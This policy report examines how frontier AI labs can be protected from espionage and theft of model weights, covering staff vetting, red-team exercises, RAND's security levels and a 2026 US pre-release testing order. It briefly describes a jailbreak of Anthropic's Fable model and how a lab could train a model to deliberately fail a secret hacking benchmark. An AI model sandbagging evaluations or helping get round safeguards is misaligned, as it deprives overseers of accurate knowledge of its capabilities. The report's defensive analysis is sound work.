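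### Three spies among 3,000 staff

Finding a few spies in a large workforce is hard partly because even a good check flags far more innocent people than spies. Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, three of whom are spies, and uses a check that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags only 2 percent of everyone else. That would be a very good check if anyone could achieve it. On average, it would flag 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 spies and 0.02 × 2,997, or about 60, innocent people. Only about one flagged person in 26 would be a spy, and the lab would have no quick way to tell which.

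Sacking everyone on the list would remove two or three spies and 60 honest employees. If the lab instead ran a second check on them, just as accurate and completely independent, the list would shrink to about 1.9 spies and 1.2 innocent people. But real checks are rarely independent. A researcher whose parents live in Shanghai may worry both investigators for the same reason, so the mistakes would fall mostly on the same few groups of staff.

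The percentages are invented, since nobody knows how many spies vetting misses. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, worked through a similar hypothetical case for polygraphs, with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 innocent people. Agencies can make the test more lenient, but then most of the spies pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

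### Who would be left to build the models

Allowing only citizens to work on frontier models would avoid the need to vet foreigners, but it would probably exclude a large share of the researchers labs rely on. Labs rarely publish their researchers' citizenship, so the best figures are indirect. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States and the rest in other countries. These figures cover universities as well as companies, and some of the people educated abroad will have become citizens since. When Meta announced a new AI laboratory in mid-2025, all eleven of the recruits it introduced to staff had taken their first degrees abroad, seven of them in China.

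Most of these people want to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. A citizenship rule would push some of them towards foreign competitors, including Chinese ones.

This has happened before. In 1950 the United States revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, on suspicion of communism. It held him for five years, then let him go to China, where he helped develop its first satellite and its long-range missiles. In a message shown at Ding's trial, one of his employees compared him to Qian, and Ding asked the employee to drop the subject.

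American law also limits what a lab may do on its own initiative. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by national origin, so a lab can't turn away applicants because they were born in China. An immigration statute separately forbids most employers to prefer citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and most new permanent residents. People on temporary work visas, whom many labs employ, don't get the same protection under that statute, but a lab that refused only the Chinese ones would still risk a claim of national-origin discrimination.

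Both laws make exceptions for government requirements. An employer may insist on citizenship where a law, an executive order or a federal contract requires it, and may reject someone who lacks a clearance that the job legally demands. A lab that wanted to exclude foreigners would therefore be much safer legally if an agency ordered it to, but it would need to check carefully whom the order covered. Export controls, which the US government has already used to bar foreign users from Anthropic models, can also cover what a foreign employee sees inside the United States, but they generally treat permanent residents and refugees like citizens. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had used export rules to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

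The clearance system has its own ban on discrimination by national origin, but its guidelines require officials to consider an applicant's foreign relatives and whether the relatives' country is known to target Americans for secrets. In practice, a naturalised citizen with parents in China will have more to explain than someone whose parents live in Ohio. An official may decide that deep ties to the United States outweigh the risk, but the applicant has to supply the evidence.

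### When vetting punishes an opinion

J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and the government knew about his communist friends and relatives when it cleared him. After the war he advised the Atomic Energy Commission and argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his clearance. A three-member board heard his case the following spring and found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason.

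The commissioners agreed by four votes to one in June 1954, about a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract and his clearance would have expired anyway. They put more weight on his associations and his character, including lies he had told security officers, than on his advice about the bomb. The lies alone might have troubled a fair board, but this board was not fair. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the commission's lawyer used classified documents that the defence was not allowed to see.

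Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. She found that the commission had broken its own rules, and that its leaders had been less concerned with protecting secrets than with discrediting him in the public debate over nuclear weapons.

Some of the people who know most about dangerous models think that companies should build them more slowly, or not sell them to the armed forces. If an agency can end a lab researcher's access by withdrawing a clearance, researchers with such views may keep quiet even if nobody threatens them. The modern guidelines cover allegiance but not views on technology, and the appeal process is better than it was in 1954. But the reasons for a refusal can still be secret, and a hostile official could find something to use against most people in their finances or foreign friendships.

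### The case for vetting, and for vetting fewer people

Skipping vetting would still be unsafe, despite these drawbacks. Labs tell governments that their models could change the balance of power between countries, yet a new engineer at a lab may face less scrutiny than a clerk at a missile factory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 series of essays that labs would eventually need clearances, constant monitoring, tests of employees' integrity and much less freedom for staff to leave. Vetting can also protect employees by giving them someone to tell if a foreign intelligence service threatens their families, a problem that a company's human resources department is poorly equipped to handle.

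China seems to have gone further in restricting researchers' freedom to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. The Information reported the next month that some DeepSeek employees had been told not to travel abroad freely, and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports. An American with a clearance has to report foreign trips and may need approval for them, but can normally resign and move abroad, though still bound to keep the secrets. Passport controls can keep an engineer from being recruited at a conference in California, but not from sending files from home, and they give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to go back. American labs would have more to lose from such controls because they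 recruit so many of their staff from other countries.

Vetting only the people who can reach the weights is more promising. Researchers at the think tank RAND recommended in 2024 that labs cut the number of people with that access and set up insider-threat programmes. Suppose 200 of the 3,000 staff in the earlier example have access, and one of the three spies is among them. The same check would have a four-in-five chance of finding that spy and would flag about four innocent people. A lab can properly investigate five people, but not 62.

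American nuclear power plants already do something similar. People who work there without an escort go through a fingerprint check against FBI records, a review of their employment and credit history, and a psychological assessment. They do not need a clearance or American citizenship for ordinary plant work. The operator decides whom to approve under federal rules and has to offer a review to anyone it turns down. A version for labs could add a search of intelligence files for the few people with the most access.

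Such a scheme would have to include the administrators who decide who else gets access, since a spy among them could let other spies in. It would still miss people like Ding, who took no weights, and many of the researchers who know the lab's training methods, since they number far more than 200. But false alarms do less harm under a narrow scheme, because the lab can move someone who fails the check to other work while it looks into the reasons, and a researcher flagged because of a relative can keep a job.

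## Testing and strengthening a lab's own defences

Vetting makes it less likely that a lab employs a spy, but it doesn't show how much a spy could access, or whether a hacker could break in without inside help. The most direct way to find out is to have skilled people attempt both. The June memorandum's offer of joint red-team exercises seems broad enough to include such tests, and the other help it offers could include fixing the weaknesses they find.

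### A break-in by appointment

Before a red-team exercise, the lab and the testers agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, which methods they may use and who can stop the exercise. The lab doesn't tell most of its security staff, because the exercise also tests whether they notice the attack. The testers might start with only the lab's public website, or the lab might give them an ordinary engineer's laptop and password to see what a dishonest engineer could reach.

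The testers then look for a chain of weaknesses. A stolen password might open a shared folder, where someone has left a script containing the key to a server that holds model weights. The testers can show that the weights could be stolen by copying out a worthless file of the same size instead. Afterwards they explain each step, the lab fixes the weaknesses, and someone tries the attack again.

Private firms sell this service, but some experts doubt that they can imitate a state's attacks. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter to test them. The attacks would combine physical break-ins, deception of staff and zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about).

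A test can expose serious weaknesses without such secrets. In 2023 a team from CISA, which is not an intelligence agency, broke into another federal agency through an unpatched web server and went unnoticed for about five months. A lab that would fail this kind of test has little to gain yet from one that uses secret methods.

### Buildings, chips and stray signals

Agencies can also review a data centre's design, ideally before construction begins. An agency that breaks into buildings abroad will probably notice weaknesses that an architect would miss. Reviewers would check where cables leave the building, who can enter the rooms that hold the model weights, and whether a contractor can access the cooling controls remotely.

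Checking hardware means opening some of the equipment, comparing it with a known good design, and examining the software built into it. A dedicated centre in Britain has done this for Huawei's telephone equipment. A lab buys too many machines to take them all apart, so an agency may help most by telling it which supplier or shipping route a foreign intelligence service has penetrated.

Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing. In 1943 engineers at Bell Labs noticed that a spike appeared on a distant oscilloscope each time an encryption machine advanced. According to a history that the NSA later declassified, they then recorded signals from a military code room while in a building about 80 feet away, and recovered roughly three quarters of the secret text. Governments use the name TEMPEST for both the study of such leaks and the protection against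 them, which includes metal shielding around rooms and filters on power lines.

Nobody is likely to copy a whole model this way, because at a thousand bits a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only a quarter of a second, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt the copy.

After a breach, an agency may recognise the attackers' methods from other victims and know where else in the network to look. This matters because the attackers may notice and hide if the lab closes one of their routes before finding the rest. Google turned to the NSA after Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2009. The Washington Post reported at the time that the planned arrangement would not let the agency see users' searches or emails. A lab would do well to settle such terms in advance, because it will have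 little time to negotiate during a breach.

### Five levels of security

Labs and officials often describe security using a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. They estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, then set five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

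| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access to weights, an elite outside red team, two independent layers of security |
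| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, testers who know how intelligence agencies work, four layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the weights being large. Two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry some 20,000 words of text a second, enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

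They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed guesses. RAND says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a basis for certification.

The scale also covers only theft of weights, so a lab could score well and still lose its training methods or let someone poison its data. RAND has since published a matching set of five levels for protecting "algorithmic insights", its term for the techniques and know-how behind new models.

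### Where the labs stand

No frontier lab appears to have published its own security level, so the scores are outsiders' estimates. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, judged in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose members include security engineers from the labs, so she had better access than most outsiders. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. The two estimates are compatible, since a lab can have many SL3 measures without having them all.

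The labs publish lists of measures and plans instead. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls alongside its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It did not claim they would keep out a determined state. Nevo, who led the RAND study, criticised Google DeepMind's plan from that period for aiming only at SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's for committing to no concrete security benchmark even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

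In March 2026 the task force released a first draft of a standard for the highest level, SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. They want labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on things that take a long time to put in place, such as buildings and chips.

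Under the draft, the weights stay in sealed-off enclaves inside a larger network with no internet connection. The rooms are shielded and normally windowless. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two approved people must be present at all times. Every program must pass tests and carry a digital signature before anyone can run it next to the weights.

This would suit a lab that uses its best model internally for research better than one that sells the model to millions of customers. It would also make it hard to train one model across several distant data centres, because large transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted disks. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, which shows interest but commits neither company to anything. The team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination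 with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme.

### Whether SL5 needs a government

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The draft standard makes that claim easier to test because it breaks SL5 into parts.

Much of this work takes money and patience but no secret knowledge. Anyone can hire guards and buy interlocking doors, encryption devices from two different suppliers and a separate network. Even the American government's construction rules for rooms where officials handle its most sensitive intelligence are largely public. Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules to protect model weights instead of classified information, and let the lab's own security chief approve the room.

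SL5 calls for processors that decrypt the weights only inside the chip and keep them safe even if someone has taken over the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the computer's main processor for this, and chip makers generally don't promise that their products will withstand physical attack. Labs would have to press suppliers for these features years ahead, because they can't be added to a finished chip. Public research money could help, but it need not come from an intelligence agency.

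Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. For companies that already build enormous data centres, competition may be a bigger obstacle than price. A lab that slows its research to protect its weights can lose ground to one that doesn't, and it would bear only part of the harm if a foreign state stole the weights. A government could address this by paying for the extra security or requiring it of every lab, neither of which requires spying.

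Secret knowledge matters for a smaller set of problems. Nevo writes that the government has withheld some of its technology for protecting hardware against tampering. The NSA blacked out large parts of its main TEMPEST standard before releasing it, so a lab can shield a room but may not know how much leakage a foreign service can exploit. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that prepares only for published attacks will therefore underestimate the threat, although outsiders can't check by how much.

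Labs can get some of this knowledge without the agencies' help. They can hire former agency staff, and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, contributed to the draft standard. Labs can also use their own models to find zero-days. Thiergart noted in 2025 that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and the NSA has since been using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses. Labs may soon have little to learn from an agency, at least about finding software flaws.

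Some gaps are due more to a lab's limited legal powers than to a lack of knowledge. A lab can't search government files on its staff, and no private guard force could stop a military assault. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

A lab could probably build most of SL5 without an intelligence agency, but it would struggle to know whether its defences worked. Passing a test by private hackers is weak evidence that the lab could stop an attacker with a billion dollars and unpublished methods.

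### Advice that anyone can read

Some of the agencies' help requires no access to a lab. In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that run models built by someone else. Its recommendations include keeping weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network, having outside experts test the system, and logging what the model receives and produces. The security vendor Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) warned that the agencies might revise it because it predates the June memorandum.

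The centre and most of the same partners followed in May 2025 with advice on data. They recommended recording where training data came from and using digital signatures, which reveal whether someone has altered a file since its owner signed it. A signature can't show that the data was harmless when it was signed, so it helps against tampering in transit but not against a poisoned web page that the lab collected itself.

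The newest joint guidance, from October 2026, lists ten practices to help organisations prepare for, recognise, contain and report incidents involving runaway AI agents (NSA, 2026). Examples include agents that reach unauthorised systems, move sensitive data or exploit flaws to gain access. This guidance is more relevant to frontier labs, because they run the most capable agents before anyone else does.

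All of this advice is voluntary, and a well-staffed lab will already know much of it. Its great advantage is that independent experts can read it and object to anything that looks wrong. The White House memorandum also ordered a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices for national security agencies, due in early October 2026. Those practices could become conditions of government contracts, which would make them mandatory for any lab that wanted the work.

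### What defence contractors did when nobody checked

The memorandum offers labs support like that given to defence contractors, but contractors also have security obligations. The NSA will filter contractors' internet lookups, scan the internet-facing parts of their networks and tell them what an attacker could exploit. To work for the Pentagon, companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet a standard called NIST SP 800-171 since the end of 2017. Its 110 requirements include multifactor login and prompt repair of flaws. RAND includes the standard among its measures for SL3.

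For years the Pentagon mostly took companies' word that they complied, and many did not. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently using multifactor login or strong passwords. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, told the Pentagon in 2021 that it scored 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In 2022 a consultant it hired put the true score at −142. The company corrected its reported score only after receiving a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

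The Pentagon has responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began writing into contracts in November 2025. Some companies may still assess themselves, but many were scheduled to need a certificate from an outside assessor starting in November 2026, and government assessors handle the top tier. A certificate shows that a company follows certain practices, but those practices may not keep out a foreign intelligence service, and the basic standard never included such a guarantee.

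Labs that accept help under the memorandum face no such standard unless their contracts impose one. The contractors' record suggests that a lab's own claim to have reached SL3 or SL4 would be worth little without an outside check. The choice of who does the checking is also a commercial question. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to labs and governments. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, but the ranking still deserves some caution.

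### When the tester knows the way in

A good red team ends up with instructions for stealing a lab's weights. If the testers come from the NSA, an agency that also breaks into networks holds those instructions. The testers might also leave behind a working account or a hidden program, by accident or on purpose.

Others could steal the instructions from the agency. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A lab could reduce this risk by keeping the full report on its own premises, where agency staff could read it but not take a copy.

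Once a lab has fixed the weaknesses, changed its passwords and keys, and rebuilt the machines that the testers touched, much of the danger is gone, because the report mostly describes an attack that no longer works. But the lab can't easily change the layout of its data centre, and the testers may have found a flaw that they did not report. To check for unreported flaws, the lab could plant a few weaknesses before the test and see whether the report lists them, though a missing one might only mean that the testers overlooked it.

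A contract can set the dates of the test, name the people who may take part, forbid the agency to use what it learns for spying, and require it to report every flaw and delete the data it collects. Executive Order 14409 is a partial precedent. Under the order, developers can give the government early access to a model subject to terms on confidentiality, insider risk, permitted use and nondisclosure (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Those terms cover access to models but not attacks on a lab's network. The June memorandum sets no comparable terms for red-teaming and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so the lab would have to negotiate its own terms.

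Limits on which systems an agency may test could be difficult to enforce. A private tester who goes beyond the agreed systems risks prosecution for hacking. An agency employee who did the same might have a defence that a private tester lacks, because the American computer crime statute does not prohibit "lawfully authorized" intelligence activity. The lab would also have to discover that the employee had gone beyond those systems.

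Technical limits don't depend as much on trust. The lab can build a copy of its network with random numbers in place of the weights, and give the testers accounts that expire when the exercise ends. It can also make them work on its own computers, which record every command, with one of its engineers in the room. But an agency won't want a company to record its secret methods, because the company could then leak them or repair the flaws they depend on. The agency is therefore least likely to let the lab watch tests that use those methods, which are the tests for which the lab most needs its help.

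Security testers can avoid this problem with a method called assumed breach. They are given an engineer's laptop and carry on from there, instead of using a secret flaw to take it over. RAND's advice for SL3 similarly assumes that attackers will have access or abilities the lab did not expect. An agency could say which starting points are realistic, and a private firm could run the test without learning the secret flaw. The exercise would show whether the lab's later defences hold, but not whether it can detect the first step.

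How much a lab should worry also depends on how secure it already is. At SL2 or SL3, an agency as capable as the NSA could probably break in anyway, so running a test adds less to its abilities than it might seem. As the lab approaches SL5, what a test reveals becomes more valuable because fewer people could discover it for themselves. By then, the lab would do better to take an agency's advice on what to test but have someone else carry out the attack.

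## Classified testing of models before release

The agencies want to test the labs' models as well as their networks, preferably before anyone outside the lab can use the models. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a formally voluntary scheme for this testing, on 2 June 2026, three days before the memorandum. But ten days after the signing, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request. Critics on both the left and the right now call the result a licensing system.

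### What the order sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme. According to the text in the Federal Register, it begins with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which roughly means how well a model can hack. A benchmark is a set of scored tasks. The order doesn't describe the tasks, but they might include finding a flaw in a large program, or getting from one hacked computer to the rest of a network. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Since the benchmark covers only hacking, a model could be alarmingly good at biology and still fall outside the definition.

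The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. He must first consult the National Cyber Director (who runs cyber policy at the White House), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials, but none of them can veto his decision. He does not have to consult CAISI, even though it had completed more than 40 model evaluations by then. Its parent agency, NIST, is consulted only on setting up the scheme as a whole.

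A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, but the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected to this in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right, but the order attaches no duties to the label. The NSA would also normally need the lab's help to test a model before release, but after release it could pay for access like anyone else.

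The developer can then let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order measures this period from the release to partners, although press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. It sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does. A lab that planned to give a model to partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April might give it to the government on 30 January, two months before the public launch.

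An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign, because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the shorter period would let labs comply "without delaying new model releases". That seems right if the government's tests run alongside the lab's own final checks and find nothing. The order doesn't specify what should happen if testers find something alarming on day 29.

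The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. A model that is good at finding flaws can help a power company repair its systems before criminals get a similar model. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. Anthropic had already given a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence in the spring. But early access is also commercially valuable, and the order gives officials a say in which companies get it.

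Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as their authority for a licensing system, but the clause doesn't stop them from using powers they already have under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly leaves intact. This makes the clause narrower than the prohibition Defense One described.

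### Why keep a benchmark secret

Public benchmarks become less reliable once their questions are online, because the questions get into training data and a model can then score well from memory. On a test of hacking ability, a lab might prefer a low score. If it knew the tasks, it could train its model to fail them while keeping most of the skill, so that the model isn't labeled as a capable hacker. A secret benchmark prevents both problems, but only if the lab never sees the questions. If the NSA typed them into the lab's own service, they would end up in the lab's records, so the agency has a reason to want a copy of the model on government computers.

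Secrecy also keeps information from attackers. The most realistic tasks might use unpatched flaws or methods that the NSA relies on. Even a list of scores could help a hacker by showing which kinds of attack the newest models can carry out.

Developers can't predict the result. A lab plans a launch months ahead and makes promises to customers, but it may learn only near the end that its model is covered. It can estimate the result with its own hacking tests, but the estimate is least reliable close to the threshold. Suppose the benchmark has 100 independent tasks, the threshold is 50 correct answers, and a model has a 48 percent chance of solving each task. Its expected score is 48, just below the threshold, but it would reach 50 or more by chance in about 38 percent of attempts.

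Outsiders also can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. A faulty scoring program might mark successful attacks as failures, or officials might set a threshold that flags the models of a company they dislike. Independent researchers often find errors in public benchmarks, but only a small group of cleared people can check a classified one.

The NSA could avoid some of these problems and keep the benefits by publishing sample tasks and a rough description of the threshold, while keeping the real questions secret. So far the threshold is classified too. A lab could send cleared employees to learn it, but they might not be able to tell the people planning the launch why the date had to change.

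### The tests that came before

Government testing of unreleased models began well before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had done about 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that companies had not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

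Labs frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards, or none, because an ordinary version would refuse many of the tasks and testers would not learn what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Intelligence agencies therefore had a possible route to unreleased models through a civilian body before the order. The order added a classified threshold and made the head of an intelligence agency the judge of it.

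The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and that some frontier companies had no agreement at all.

### Anthropic loses two models for 18 days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with safeguards against misuse, and offered Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a smaller group. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

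The department used export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this their first known use against a particular frontier model.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a program and fix any flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small.

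Testing before the launch had not prevented any of this. Anthropic said that it had worked with the American government, Britain's AISI and private firms, and that together they had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company had warned at the launch that narrower ones probably existed. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no lab could release a new model.

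Export controls were also a poor way to deal with a faulty safeguard. A jailbreak is as useful to American criminals as to foreign ones, but the order applied only to foreigners. It removed the danger posed by American users only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. According to the Reuters account of his letter in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones. DW reported that Lutnick also said the department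 could bring back the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It was unclear at the time what Anthropic had changed to win that approval, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5, Defense One reported, so another department had temporarily cut off parts of the agency at the centre of the new testing scheme.

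### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It told the government beforehand about its plans and what the models could do, and agreed when the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". He said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked "the government picking the customers".

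It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the partners. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government about their participation, while Axios described them as approved customers. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

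The delay was 12 days, well under the 30 that the order would allow. But officials were still writing the framework that OpenAI was following, and the public accounts mention neither a benchmark score nor a finding that GPT-5.6 was a covered frontier model. OpenAI also knew what had just happened to Anthropic, whose models were still unavailable to the public when OpenAI agreed to the request.

### A framework only some companies may read

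On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework, so many people expected to read it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official said (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials presented the framework to invited companies the next day. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers.

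The known details come from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly. In The Wall Street Journal, Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) reported a narrower version, in which the relevant abilities are hacking skills measured by benchmarks. This version is closer to the order. Under either version, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the companies most likely to be affected, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

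During the review, the models would sit in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. These protections are sensible, but if the government holds its own copy of a model, foreign spies have a second place to steal it from. The Congressional Research Service raises the related concern that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

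Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Testers would then see what the public would get, including the safeguards, which were the issue with Fable. But a problem found so close to release is more likely to delay the launch. Someone would also still have to test a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do if jailbroken.

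The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, although testing before release matters most for them. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The administration has other reasons to favour open models. On the day of the industry meetings, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open models to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

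Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that a voluntary American scheme could hardly have covered Chinese open models anyway, but that isn't a reason to exempt American ones. The exemption may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the same meetings that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

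Keeping the framework private also makes it less likely to work. Some in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials did not invite may not volunteer for a review whose terms they can't read. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules for AI, objected on the public's behalf in a post quoted by Fortune (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

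By the end of August the NSA was asking for more than the framework seems to offer. Its deputy director, Kosiba, asked for "all the models", without limiting the request to covered or closed ones, though he may have had more than testing in mind. Defense One noted that he did not name any company or say whether one had yet provided an unreleased model, and that his remarks did not show that the testing programme was fully running.

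### Cooperation or a licence

Supporters of the scheme can point out that the order has no penalty for a lab that declines. Trump insisted on the shorter review period to avoid slowing companies down. In the spring some officials wanted the government to see new models first, but without the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The three leading labs had all agreed to government testing before the order existed, and they commented on the draft. Hoefer calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". Cairncross argues that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, and that government and companies need a flexible way to exchange information instead.

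On this view, the Fable affair was a separate matter. The Commerce Department used an old export power against a model already on sale because of a specific security worry. OpenAI then agreed to a short delay, as a responsible company might when officials ask for time to check a model that could help hackers.

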